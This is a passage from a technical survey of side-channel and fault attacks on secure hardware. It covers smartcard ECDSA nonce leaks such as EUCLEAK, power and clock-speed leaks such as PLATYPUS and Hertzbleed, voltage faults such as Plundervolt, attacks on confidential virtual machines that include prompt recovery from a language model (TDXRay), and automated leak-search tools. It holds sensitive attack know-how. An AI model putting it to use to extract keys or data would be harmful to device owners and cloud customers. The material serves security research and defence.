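The certificate therefore puts a lower limit on the effort required for the attacks the laboratory found within its budget. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip. Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues, including engineers from the chip maker NXP and the card maker Idemia, concluded that how well such evaluations capture a product's true security depends on how close the evaluator's strategy comes to the best possible attack.

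### Minerva and TPM-Fail

Several certified chips have failed in how they compute ECDSA, a signature scheme common in login keys and passports. For each signature, the chip picks a random number k, the nonce, and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here d is the private key, h is a digest of the message, r is a number derived from k, and N is a public constant. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k for one signature can rearrange the formula to get d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N. Even a few bits of k from each of many signatures are enough, because a method called lattice reduction can combine them.

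Minerva, published in 2020, showed that an Atmel smartcard chip with a US government security certificate signed slightly faster when the nonce was shorter. The attack recovered the private key from the timing of about 2,100 signatures, without any probe. Five software libraries had the same kind of leak.

TPM-Fail, disclosed in 2019, found similar leaks in two trusted platform modules (TPMs), which hold a computer's keys and help check the software it starts. One was Intel's firmware TPM, and the other was an STMicroelectronics chip with a Common Criteria certificate. Attackers did not need to hold the device to exploit the leaks. A program on the same computer could recover a key from Intel's TPM in 4 to 20 minutes, and the researchers recovered the key of a server for encrypted connections by timing 45,000 connection attempts over a network.

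### EUCLEAK

Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure elements, used the extended Euclidean algorithm to compute k⁻¹, the inverse of the nonce k. The algorithm's steps take different amounts of time depending on the numbers involved. To protect k, Infineon multiplied it by a random mask before the inversion, but the mask was only 32 bits long. Roche showed that an attacker can measure the timing of the individual steps from the chip's electromagnetic emissions and use it to work out the masked nonce. Since there are only about 4.3 billion possible masks, the attacker can then search for the right one and compute the private key.

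The target was the YubiKey 5, a USB key for logging in to websites. Its chip is hard to study because the owner cannot choose or read the keys inside. Roche bought a cheap programmable smartcard with a closely related Infineon chip, on which he could load known keys and run signature verification. Infineon had left verification without the mask because it involves no secrets. Roche worked out the algorithm from this card, then confirmed the attack on the YubiKey. The project took two years, with long breaks.

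Roche's basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey measurements he used a better oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, but he was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. An attacker needs a few minutes to measure the YubiKey, plus time to cut open its plastic case and, to keep the owner from noticing, repair it. The analysis then took about 24 hours, but Roche thought further engineering could reduce this to less than one hour. Each website has its own key on the device, so each requires a separate measurement. If the YubiKey serves as a second login step, the attacker also needs the victim's password. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reported that the security company NCC Group had reproduced the attack.

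Roche estimates that the flaw was in Infineon's chips for 14 years and went undetected in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing. In an unofficial tally using ENISA's table, his attack scores between 22 and 26 points, depending on how many kinds of expert it required and how the related smartcard is counted. That is well below the 31 needed for the highest rating, so a laboratory that had found the flaw should have refused that rating. The evaluators had access to the source code, which Roche lacked.

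Infineon lengthened the mask and had a working patch by July 2024, but most chips already in use cannot receive it. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had switched to its own cryptographic code that May. Owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so keys sold with earlier versions remain vulnerable. A website can limit the damage by checking the counter that a login key increases with each use, because the counts on a copied key and the original soon differ. Roche still advises using the affected keys because they protect against phishing, a far more common threat than theft by someone equipped to copy the key.

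He believes that all Infineon security chips using the company's cryptographic code had the flaw. These chips are used in passports, cars and cryptocurrency wallets, though he did not test the attack on those products. Large card makers such as Thales and Idemia usually write their own code, which limits how many cards the flaw affects.

### How far the record of bank cards and SIMs goes

People have carried bank cards and SIMs for decades, and there are few public reports of criminals extracting keys from them by physical attack. This suggests that the chips protect their secrets well enough for these uses, but reports are also rare partly because an attacker gains little from each card. Each card normally has its own key, so breaking one gives access to a single account. ENISA gives the example of an online system that deactivates a card's keys within days of its loss, which makes an attack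 that takes a week useless. Issuers also replace each generation of cards after three to five years.

In 1999, Kocher and colleagues warned that a very large number of products vulnerable to power analysis were in use. If criminals made little use of the technique then, better chips alone cannot explain the lack of known thefts since. Such thefts are also hard to detect, because measuring a card's power use does not damage it. SIM cards can be vulnerable too. In 2015, a group in Shanghai used power analysis to copy eight 3G and 4G SIMs from various operators and manufacturers.

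When many devices share a secret, extracting it from one chip can be worthwhile even if the attack takes a year. In July 2025, the Polish laboratory Security Explorations reported that it had extracted a private key and its certificate from an eSIM chip, a SIM built into a device, that ran Kigen's software. The attack exploited flaws in the software that runs the chip's applications and needed no power measurements. Kigen pointed out that the attack required physical access to the chip and the use of publicly known test keys. But mobile operators trusted the certificate, so the researchers could use it to download and read the subscription data that several operators prepare for their customers' eSIMs. Kigen issued a patch, and the industry changed the test profile whose keys had made the attack possible.

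## Power and voltage attacks that need only software

An attacker needs physical access to a smartcard to record its power use with a probe and an oscilloscope, or to cause faults in it. Processors in laptops, phones and servers measure their own energy use and change their voltage and clock speed to save power and avoid overheating. Operating systems gave software access to some of these functions, and since 2017 researchers have used them to extract keys and cause computing errors without touching the machine.

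### The energy counter

Since 2011, Intel processors have had a feature called running average power limit (RAPL), which keeps power use below set limits. According to *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring* (2026), its counters add up the energy used, in microjoules, and update about every millisecond. Separate counters cover the whole chip, its cores and the main memory. For years, Linux let any program read these counters before and after some work and subtract to find how much energy the work took.

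In *PLATYPUS* (2020), Lipp, Kogler and colleagues used Intel's energy counters for power analysis. They found that the counter for the cores updates every 50 microseconds, 20 times as often as Intel had documented. That interval is 200,000 cycles on a 4-gigahertz processor, while a single AES encryption takes at most a few hundred and uses too little energy to register. They therefore had the victim encrypt the same input about 16 million times for each reading.

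Lipp and colleagues attacked victims that used AES-NI, processor instructions that perform AES without table lookups and so resist timing and cache attacks. The energy these instructions use still depends slightly on how many bits change from one round of the cipher to the next. In the quietest test, the correlation between the number of changed bits and the readings was 0.018, about a tenth of the 0.2 in the smartcard example. They counted a correlation as real if it exceeded 4/√N, where N is the number of readings. With two million readings, this threshold is 0.0028, low enough for the right key to stand out.

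| Target | Attacker | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key in an SGX enclave, quiet machine | Ordinary program | 26 hours | Whole key |
| The same, realistic conditions | Ordinary program | 277 hours | 12 of 16 bytes, the rest by trial |
| AES key in the Linux kernel | Ordinary program | 50 hours | 15 of 16 bytes |
| 512-bit RSA key in an SGX enclave | Controls the operating system | 100 minutes | Whole key |
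| Location of the kernel in memory | Ordinary program | 20 seconds | Found in all 500 runs |

The AES attacks require the victim to encrypt a very large amount of data under one key, with inputs the attacker knows. Each reading covers about 270 megabytes, so two million readings cover more than 500 terabytes.

The RSA attack needed far fewer measurements because the attacker controlled the operating system, a situation SGX is meant to withstand. With a precisely set timer, the attacker can interrupt an enclave after every instruction. Interrupting just before an instruction finishes makes the processor start it again, so the attacker can measure the same instruction as many times as needed. In the library Mbed TLS, a 1 in the key led to a vector instruction that uses a lot of power, while a 0 led to a different instruction at the same point. The attack detected the difference in the core's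 voltage, which the processor also reports. The test key was at most a quarter as long as real RSA keys.

The attack program looked for the kernel by trying to access each of the 512 addresses where Linux might have put it. Accessing an unmapped address uses more energy, because the processor searches the page tables before the access fails. The success rate fell to 22% when other programs kept the machine half busy.

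### Restricting and blurring the readings

When PLATYPUS became public in November 2020, Linux stopped ordinary programs from reading the counters. Oberhuber (2025), in lecture slides from Graz, describes this as a one-line change. *DeepTheft* (2023), which used the counters to work out the structure of neural networks, reported that ordinary programs now read only zeros, but that some of Amazon's rented cloud machines still allowed access.

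The Linux change does not protect SGX, because a malicious operating system can reverse it. Intel therefore issued microcode that blurs the readings when SGX is on. *Uncovering Software-Based Power Side-Channel Attacks on Apple M1/M2 Systems* (2023) describes the method as adding random noise and changing the update interval, while Oberhuber describes a switch from measured energy to a modelled figure. Either way, the readings should no longer differ when the same instruction handles different data. The blurred readings still revealed the kernel's location, so only the Linux restriction defends against that attack.

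### Readings that the fix missed

Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a separate computer that lets staff monitor and restart the machine remotely. In *OOPS!*, Mishra, Arya and colleagues found that this controller can read the processor's energy use by a route that Intel's filter does not cover. The controller's readings had a correlation of 0.71 with the unfiltered counter and 0.04 with the filtered one. On a 2023 Intel server processor with the filter on, the researchers recovered 2048-bit RSA keys from SGX and AES keys from TDX. TDX is Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts to keep out the computer's operator. The attacker must control both the controller and the host's software, as a dishonest cloud provider would. Intel finished its analysis in November 2024 and considers attacks through this route out of scope for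 SGX and TDX.

AMD's confidential virtual machines had a similar problem. In *PowerHooK*, Oberhuber, Unterguggenberger and colleagues (2026) made the processor repeatedly run the same piece of a victim's code ahead of time and discard the result, while a malicious hypervisor read the energy counter. The repetition removed enough noise to recover AES key bytes from 1,320 samples in an experimental setting. AMD (2026) replied that SEV-SNP, the newest version of its technology, has an option to restrict the hypervisor's access to the counter, so the protection depends on whether that option is on.

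Graphics cards also report their power use to software. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) compared an Nvidia RTX 5080's power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket over 49 runs. For every extra watt the card reported, the meter showed an extra 0.97 watts. The card's readings came once a second, compared with 20,000 times a second for Intel's core counter. They are accurate enough to track how hard a card is working, but not necessarily fast enough to reveal a key.

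### Hertzbleed: how power becomes time

Blocking every energy reading would still leave a leak that needs only a clock. Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, in *Hertzbleed* (2022), traced it through three links:

1. Power depends on data, as in a smartcard. More 1s, or more changing bits, use more energy.
2. Clock speed depends on power. An Intel i7-9700 under full load ran at 4.5 gigahertz for about eight seconds, using more than its long-term limit of 65 watts. It then slowed down and kept switching between neighbouring speeds to stay at the limit.
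3. Time depends on clock speed. A job of four billion cycles takes 0.909 seconds at 4.4 gigahertz and 0.930 seconds at 4.3.

Hertzbleed showed that data can affect a processor's power use and, through it, the clock speed. Its test was a loop that kept shifting the bits of a 64-bit number. The processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 gigahertz whether the number contained 16, 32 or 48 ones, but it spent more time at the lower speed when there were more ones.

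Running time is the number of cycles divided by the clock speed, and constant-time code fixes only the number of cycles. Clock speed can vary with power use, which can depend on the key, so a program can follow every constant-time rule and still take longer for some keys than for others. This is hard to exploit because the clock responds to total power use over millions of cycles, in which one key bit normally makes no visible difference.

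Wang and colleagues found a way to magnify the timing difference in SIKE, then a candidate for a post-quantum standard. SIKE's decryption step works through the key one bit at a time. An attacker who knows the first few bits can construct a ciphertext that makes the calculation produce a zero if the next bit differs from the one before. All later steps then multiply zeros by zeros, which uses less power, so the processor runs faster and replies sooner.

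To test one bit of a key in Cloudflare's CIRCL library, the attacker sent 300 copies of such a ciphertext at once and timed the last reply. It took at most 660.2 milliseconds to arrive if the zeros had appeared and at least 662.5 if they had not, a difference of about a third of one percent. The attacker repeated this 400 times for each bit and took the median. Recovering the 378-bit key took 36 hours, and the same attack on Microsoft's library took 89 hours. The attacker could reach the server only over the network, but both machines were on the same fast network.

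Cloudflare and Microsoft now reject such ciphertexts before using the key, which slows decryption by 5% and 11% respectively. Mathematicians have since broken SIKE with an unrelated attack. According to the project's page, *Hertzbleed Attack*, follow-up work in 2023 found that the leak also affects constant-time versions of ECDSA and of Classic McEliece, another post-quantum scheme. The same researchers used the leak to steal pixels from other websites in Chrome, at one to three pixels per second. The pixels affected how much power the built-in graphics processor used, and this slowed the main processor's clock.

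### What the vendors advise

Researchers at Intel had found the same effect independently. *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022) lists three conditions for an attack: the victim's power use depends on a secret, the processor reaches a limit while the victim is running, and the attacker can time the victim. An attacker with administrator rights can meet the second condition by lowering the limit. The researchers did this to recover a complete AES key on one Intel processor in 25 hours, using fewer than two million timings. On an AMD processor, they recovered 14 of the 16 key bytes in 16 hours.

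An ordinary program cannot change the processor's power limit. In one test the victim used 83 watts, and nothing leaked with the limit at 110 watts. When the researchers ran a program that used a lot of power alongside it, the processor reached the limit and the leak appeared. But with default settings the processor averages its power use over almost a minute, so each timing took one second instead of 45 milliseconds. At that rate, the eight million timings used in some of their tests would take three months. They judged it infeasible to recover AES keys this way, though possible for algorithms that need fewer measurements.

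Intel's *Software Developer Guidance for Power Advisory* (2022) lists all Intel processors as affected by the problem and rates its severity as medium. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a microcode fix, because processors are supposed to change their clock speed to save power. They left the problem to the programmers of cryptographic libraries. Intel's own library adds random noise after every fixed amount of AES data, which makes an attack take longer but doesn't remove the leak. AMD recommends masking, hiding the signal or changing keys often. AMD's *IOLeak* (2025), a bulletin about a newer attack that combines clock speed changes with input and output delays, repeats this advice.

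Users can also switch off frequency boost, the feature that lets a processor run above its base speed. This stopped the leak in the Hertzbleed experiments but slows the processor considerably. Intel, quoted in HKCERT's *New Hertzbleed side channel attack affects Intel AMD CPUs*, says the leak occurs whenever the system reaches a power or current limit, with or without boost. The Hertzbleed researchers also warn that switching off boost may not be enough on some machines.

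### Collide+Power

These attacks all depend on how a particular program handles its key. *Collide+Power* (Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues, 2023) showed that power can reveal data regardless of what the program does with it. The attacker fills part of the cache with a chosen value, which the victim's data then replaces. The energy this takes again depends on how many bits change. If the victim's data is 0101, no bits change when it replaces 0101, and all four change when it replaces 1010. By trying different values, the attacker can work out the data. Measuring each value and the same value with every bit flipped, then subtracting one measurement from the other, strengthened the signal almost ninefold.

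The attack leaked 4.82 bits per hour when the victim kept using the data on the other thread of the same core, so a 128-bit key would take about 27 hours. A second version, which pulls data from the kernel's memory into the cache as Meltdown does, leaked 0.136 bits per hour, or a 128-bit key in 39 days. Without energy readings, the attacker has to rely on changes in clock speed and needs about 133 times as many measurements. Kogler and colleagues estimated that the second version would then take more than a year per bit under realistic conditions, unless someone finds a faster way to bring the victim's data into the cache.

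AMD (2023) rated the flaw as low severity and suggested settings that keep the clock speed steadier. Masking is not a general remedy, because the attack can target any data in the cache and few programs outside cryptography use masking.

### Chips that broadcast their own leakage

Some chips can leak at a distance because they contain a radio. In 2018, researchers at the French institute Eurecom described Screaming Channels, an attack on chips that combine a processor and a radio transmitter on one piece of silicon, which many Bluetooth devices use. Electrical noise from the processor gets into the transmitter, which amplifies and broadcasts it along with the intended signal. The researchers recovered an AES key from a Bluetooth chip ten metres away, in a room shielded from other radio signals. The attacker needs an antenna but, unlike in EUCLEAK, does not have to open or touch the device.

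### Faults from software control of voltage

A processor also makes mistakes if its voltage is too low for its clock speed. Signals must pass through a chain of transistors before the next clock tick. At 4 gigahertz, ticks are 0.25 nanoseconds apart. If a calculation takes 0.22 nanoseconds, the result is ready in time, but if a lower voltage slows it to 0.27, the processor may store a wrong value. Raising the clock speed can cause the same error because it shortens the time between ticks.

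In CLKSCREW (2017), researchers at Columbia University attacked a Nexus 6 phone through its voltage and frequency settings. The phone's kernel could set the two separately, and the hardware did not reject unsafe combinations. An attacker who controlled the kernel could therefore cause errors in TrustZone, a protected part of Arm processors that is meant to be safe even from the kernel. These errors let the attacker recover an AES key and make TrustZone accept code that the attacker had signed.

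Plundervolt, which a group of European universities disclosed in December 2019, did the same to SGX. Intel's processors had an undocumented register for adjusting voltage, which some laptop owners used to reduce heat. An administrator could lower the voltage just enough to make multiplications go wrong inside an enclave while the rest of the system kept running. One faulty RSA signature was then enough to calculate the private key, as in the smartcard attack. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), a survey of such attacks, lists work that caused faults in AMD's Zen processors by controlling their voltage.

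Intel disabled the register through microcode and firmware updates, and let anyone relying on an enclave check remotely that it was off. This closed Plundervolt's route completely, but owners could no longer lower their laptops' voltage. Phone makers can't do the same, because a kernel must change the clock speed to save battery, but they can build in limits that software cannot override. Mishra and colleagues mention that researchers have also caused faults through a server's management controller, which Intel's updates did not cover.

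### Which fixes removed the cause

| Leak or fault | Main fix | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Energy counter, read by ordinary programs | Access for administrators only | Power sensors that a system still leaves open |
| Energy counter, read by a hostile host | Blurred readings (Intel), optional restriction (AMD) | Readings through the management controller; hosts without the restriction |
| Clock speed | Advice to programmers | Libraries without masking or similar protection |
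| Collide+Power | Optional settings for a steadier clock | Any data in a shared cache, at a few bits per hour at best |
| Voltage control | Register disabled | Other routes to the voltage supply |

Only the last fix removed the attacker's means of causing the problem, which was practical for Intel because few customers needed the register. Restricting the energy counter was almost as practical, but the chip's power use still depends on its data, so each new way of measuring power needs its own restriction. AMD (2026) warns programmers that making the readings coarser helps but does not prevent attacks. Clock speed is harder still to fix, because a processor that did not adjust its speed to its power use would have to run slowly all the time or risk overheating. Rowhammer, the other fault that software can cause, is also hard to prevent because it needs only ordinary memory reads, which no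 vendor can disable.

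## Confidential virtual machines against a hostile host

Cloud providers rent confidential virtual machines to customers who want to process medical records, payments or private chats on hardware they don't control. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory to keep out the computer's operator. This design treats the hypervisor, which normally enforces isolation, as a potential attacker. Wilke (2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck, describes two protections: access restrictions are meant to stop software attacks, and memory encryption is meant to stop physical ones. Researchers have since defeated both, in some cases using only software that a cloud provider controls and in others using a circuit board that costs less than $200.

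### Encryption, ownership and signed reports

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX give each confidential virtual machine its own encryption key, which stays inside the processor. Data is unencrypted in caches and registers, and the memory controller encrypts it on the way to the memory chips.

Encryption alone does not stop a hypervisor from tampering, because the hypervisor normally decides which physical page holds each page of the guest's memory. It could swap one encrypted page for another so that the guest uses the wrong data. Schlüter and Shinde report in *STALEUS* that attacks of this kind worked on two earlier versions of AMD's technology. SEV-SNP therefore adds the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each 4,096-byte page, and the processor checks it on every access. A separate security processor on the same chip sets up this table. On Intel's processors, the TDX module, a program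 that Intel signs, controls the guest's page tables, and the hypervisor has to request every change from it.

The customer also needs to know that the virtual machine is genuine. When the machine starts, the trusted part of the processor computes a digest of the machine's software, called the launch measurement. On request, it signs an attestation report containing this measurement, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and only then sends passwords or data. Some of Nvidia's server graphics cards, including the H100, protect data and produce reports in a similar way, so that a confidential virtual machine can use them to run AI models.

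### What the host still controls

The host decides when the guest runs, when to interrupt it and which programs share caches with it. It also controls the BIOS, the firmware that configures the machine at start-up, and its staff can open the case. A smartcard's holder has similar power over the hardware, but the card keeps its secrets inside one tamper-resistant chip, while a server processor has to send data over exposed wires to removable memory modules.

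SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes how researchers used a malicious hypervisor to inject false interrupts that change a guest's data and the path its program takes. In another attack SecurityWeek covered, researchers ran the guest one instruction at a time and read the processor's performance counters after each step, which revealed the outcome of branches that depend on secrets.

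TDX makes some of these attacks harder because it defends against a host running the guest one instruction at a time and does not let the host edit the guest's page tables directly. But both AMD and Intel exclude leaks through caches and other shared components from what they promise to prevent, and expect customers' software to handle those leaks.

### TDXRay: reading prompts through a closed door

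Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, in *TDXRay*, made public in April 2026, tested how much leaks through TDX when the guest runs ordinary software. Their method uses a function that lets the host temporarily block some of the guest's pages, which it needs when it moves memory around. It works like this:

1. The host blocks every page it wants to watch.
2. When the guest touches one of them, the processor stops the guest and tells the host which page it was.
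3. The host unblocks that page alone and lets the guest continue.
4. When the guest reaches the next blocked page, the host checks which lines of the previous page are in the cache, blocks that page again and repeats the process.

The host can check whether a guest has used a cache line by trying to read that memory without the guest's key. It receives only a fixed pattern, but the read takes longer if the guest has used the line, because the processor must first remove the guest's copy from the cache. In ordinary cache attacks, by contrast, a cached line is faster to read. On one Xeon, the read took about 350 cycles if the guest had not touched the line and over 150 cycles more if it had. A more reliable version uses an Intel feature that runs a group of memory accesses as a single transaction. The transaction fails if the guest has the line in its innermost cache, so the host doesn't have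 to time the read. With this version, Hornetz and colleagues recovered part of the first key byte from a table-based AES program in all 1,000 attempts, which took 89 milliseconds each.

The main target was a language model. The attack resembles the one that read a model's replies from the cache, but here the attacker watches the table lookup that turns the user's prompt into tokens. The attacker first sends its own prompts to find the table in the guest's memory, and must repeat this only if the program restarts. After that, one recording was enough to recover a victim's prompt. The recovered prompts were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. Confidential graphics cards do not help, because the lookup happens on the main processor. The attack requires a known vocabulary, which most models have because their developers adapt them from public models.

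Intel replied in a security announcement, *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the virtual machine can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance against side channels. AMD's own *TDXRay* (2026) classified the techniques as known and out of scope for SEV-SNP, and recommended constant-time algorithms.

Intel is right about this particular leak. Hornetz and colleagues wrote a lookup for Llama 3.2's 128,000 tokens whose memory accesses do not depend on the text, and the extra time was acceptable because running the model takes much longer. But the guidance has to cover every program that handles private data, including databases, spreadsheets and the guest's own operating system. Little of that software is constant-time, and customers choose confidential virtual machines partly to run existing software unchanged. Hornetz and colleagues also propose a hardware change that would let the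 host's and guest's copies of a cache line coexist. This would remove the signals from slow reads and failed transactions, but the host could still see which pages the guest uses.

### Mior and Skyfall

TDXRay reveals which memory a guest uses, and the attacker has to infer the rest. Two attacks on SEV-SNP that became public in November 2026 obtained the protected data itself.

Mior, an attack from ETH Zurich, interferes with the security processor while it sets up the Reverse Map Table. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers changed the chip's memory routing so that the security processor wrote part of the table to a graphics card they controlled. They believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the right ones. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the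 real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, was never filled in.

The hypervisor could then rewrite the table's protections. The attackers switched on debugging for a virtual machine whose owner had forbidden it, and used the security processor's debugging commands to read and change the virtual machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, which then received validly signed reports describing the harmless software.

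Mior requires control of the hypervisor, the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card. A cloud provider controls all of these, but a hacker who has only broken into the hypervisor may not. The team tested the attack on one processor, an EPYC 9135, with a modified BIOS. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own page, lists it among several attacks that corrupt the routing on the chip. Another of these, Fabricked, also redirected memory traffic during start-up, and Tom's Hardware reported a 100% success rate for it too. STALEUS changes a setting so that the security processor ignores data in the main cores' caches and acts on stale copies in memory. *RMPocalypse* (2025) needed to overwrite only eight bytes of the Reverse Map Table during start-up.

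AMD can fix each of these flaws, but all of them exploit either the short period before the table is protected or the security processor's reliance on connections that an untrusted host helps configure. A lasting fix would have to stop the host from influencing those connections at all.

Skyfall, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, extends the transient scheduler attacks on AMD processors. The cache predicts where data is stored from a short hash of its address, which speeds up lookups. According to the project's page, *SKYFALL*, the processor also does this for addresses that only privileged or internal operations use. An attacker can use one of its own addresses with the same hash to make the processor briefly select the secret data, then recover that data through timing.

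Microcode normally clears such leftover data. Skyfall showed that when the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor caches part of the machine's saved state before the failure and then skips the usual clearing. The attack recovered the contents of a guest's registers and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, the researchers changed the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, but they say a real attacker could instead run the guest step by step until that moment. Unlike Mior, Skyfall only reads data, so it cannot alter a guest's memory or forge its reports.

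AMD's firmware for Mior and its microcode for Skyfall are dated 12 August 2026. Providers get the complete fix through server makers, to whom AMD planned to send platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior.

### Listening to the memory bus

Some attackers can also insert an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. In 2025 researchers published three interposer attacks on confidential computing.

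Battering RAM works on DDR4 memory and costs $50. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that it behaves normally during start-up, passes the processor's checks and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt a guest's encrypted memory or replace it with an old copy, on both SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX.

WireTap and TEE.fail read memory traffic without altering it. WireTap recorded the traffic to DDR4 memory and recovered a key that SGX uses to sign reports, and TEE.fail did the same with DDR5, the memory in current servers. Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs* puts the cost of the TEE.fail interposer at under $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system to make the victim's secrets cross the memory bus at the right time.

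These attacks read secrets from encrypted traffic without finding the encryption key. Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. (Equal values at different addresses produce different ciphertexts.) Suppose a program swaps two numbers in memory if a secret bit is 1 and, to stay constant-time, writes both numbers either way. The ciphertext changes if the bit is 1 but stays the same if it is 0, because the program then writes the old values back. Someone watching the memory bus can therefore read the secret bit, even though the program follows every constant-time rule. OffSeq's *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets from Intel and AMD* reports that OpenSSL's constant-time code leaked in this way.

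### What a stolen signing key is worth

TEE.fail's most valuable target was the code that signs attestation reports. RedGem reports that the researchers extracted ECDSA keys from the Intel enclave that both SGX and TDX attestation depend on. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for an unprotected virtual machine. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that the signature is valid even if the machine's processor comes from another manufacturer. Nvidia's reports were easier to misuse because they do not identify the virtual machine using the card. The attackers took a valid report from one card and presented it for work that ran unprotected elsewhere.

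The attacker can therefore buy one genuine server, attach the interposer in private, and use the stolen key to sign attestation reports for any number of other machines, without touching the server that will receive the customer's data. Customers cannot tell these reports from genuine ones by checking the signature, so they cannot rely on any report signed with the stolen key until the manufacturer revokes it.

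Customers could reduce this risk if attestation reports also proved which machine they were connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with ordinary encrypted connections. An attacker could silently divert a connection to a compromised machine after the customer had verified a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp.

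### Who is supposed to be kept out

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no mitigations for TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. AMD had stated this limit in its technical paper before the attack, and Intel also treated memory-bus attacks as out of scope. Memory encryption still protects against someone who steals a memory module and reads it later, since a single copy of the ciphertext reveals little.

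Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Confidential virtual machines appeal mainly to customers who do not trust their provider's staff and buildings, such as European governments that want to use foreign-owned clouds, since customers who do trust them get much of the protection they need from an ordinary virtual machine. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists the people who could install an interposer: technicians with access to the racks, anyone who handles the server during delivery, and providers acting under a legal order.

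The exclusion matters less to a customer who mainly fears hackers breaking into the provider's hypervisor. Confidential virtual machines improve that customer's security if the provider promptly installs fixes such as those for Mior. A customer who fears the provider itself is relying on a protection that neither vendor offers.

### What stronger encryption would cost

DDRop showed that the problem is not limited to deterministic encryption. Its interposer, built from $159 of parts, works at the full speed of DDR5. It causes an error in the command for a chosen write, so the memory module discards the write, and then blocks the signal that would report the error. The processor later reads the old data, which decrypts correctly. On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues discarded the writes that clear a new page table, so the table kept entries they had prepared. Their virtual machine could then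 reach any physical address, which let them read another guest's memory and forge their own machine's launch measurement. TDX's optional, stronger integrity mode stops tampering with other guests, but the forged measurement still worked.

The processor can address both deterministic encryption and the lack of freshness (a guarantee that data is the latest version) by keeping a counter for each 64-byte line. It increases the counter at every write and includes it in the encryption, so the same value encrypts differently each time. An eight-byte counter adds 12.5% to the memory needed for each line, and reading a line may require another read to fetch its counter.

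The attacker could still restore an old counter along with the old data, so the processor must also protect the counters. It usually does this with a tree in which each counter protects eight counters in the level below, and the top counter stays inside the processor, where the attacker can't reach it. For a server with one terabyte of memory, the tree has eleven levels outside the processor. In the worst case, a single read requires eleven more, though caching the upper levels avoids most of them. The tree and an eight-byte integrity tag for each line together take up about 27% as much space as the protected memory, or some 270 gigabytes. More compact counters would reduce this.

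Intel's first SGX processors guaranteed freshness, but only for a protected region of 128 megabytes. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that later designs dropped the guarantee to handle large cloud workloads. Restoring it would probably require new processors, because the memory controller does this work in hardware. Until then, programs can add a fresh random number to each secret before storing it, which hides repeated values but does not prevent discarded writes. Even complete encryption with freshness would leave addresses visible on the bus, so software would still have to keep secrets out of its memory access patterns.

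## Programs and AI agents that search processors for leaks

Researchers manually found most of the attacks described so far. Since about 2020 they have also written programs that search for leaks. In 2026 several groups gave parts of this work to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task, runs tools and reacts to the results. The search programs have found new processor leaks. In the studies published so far, the agents have reproduced known attacks and measured how chips behave, but the only new leaks they found were in an operating system.

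### Comparing a processor with a list of permitted leaks

Vendors do not publish their processors' internal designs, so a search program has to test the chip from the outside. It generates short programs, runs each one with different secrets and looks for differences in what an attacker could observe, such as which cache sets the program used. Some differences are expected, because a program that uses a secret as an address can leave different traces for different secrets on any processor with a cache. The search program therefore needs a precise statement, called a contract, of what a program may reveal. Under a simple contract, a program may reveal every address it reads or writes, and nothing else.

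Suppose a generated program contains a bounds check that fails, followed by a read that the program should skip. The read would load line 3 of a table if the secret is 3, and line 7 if it is 7. The search program first runs both cases in an emulator, which follows the instructions exactly and so skips the read. Both cases access the same addresses there, so under the contract an attacker should see no difference. The search program then runs both cases on the real processor and records which cache sets they use. If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, it loads line 3 in one case and line 7 in the other, so the traces differ and the search program reports a leak.

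This leak is Spectre v1, which is already known. Researchers can add it to the contract by also letting the attacker learn the addresses that a program would read if its conditional branches went the wrong way. The emulator then lists line 3 for one secret and line 7 for the other. Since the contract now permits this difference, the search program ignores the pair and reports only leaks with other causes.

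*ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists several programs of this kind. Osiris, from 2021, generated instruction sequences and tested whether they formed timing channels. Revizor, from 2022, tested processors against contracts. Oleksenko and colleagues used Revizor's successor to find the transient scheduler attacks. It also covers switches between virtual machines, kernels and processes, and checks whether one party's secrets affect what another can observe. Writing a contract takes expert work, and a 2026 tool called malcos tries to derive one from measurements instead.

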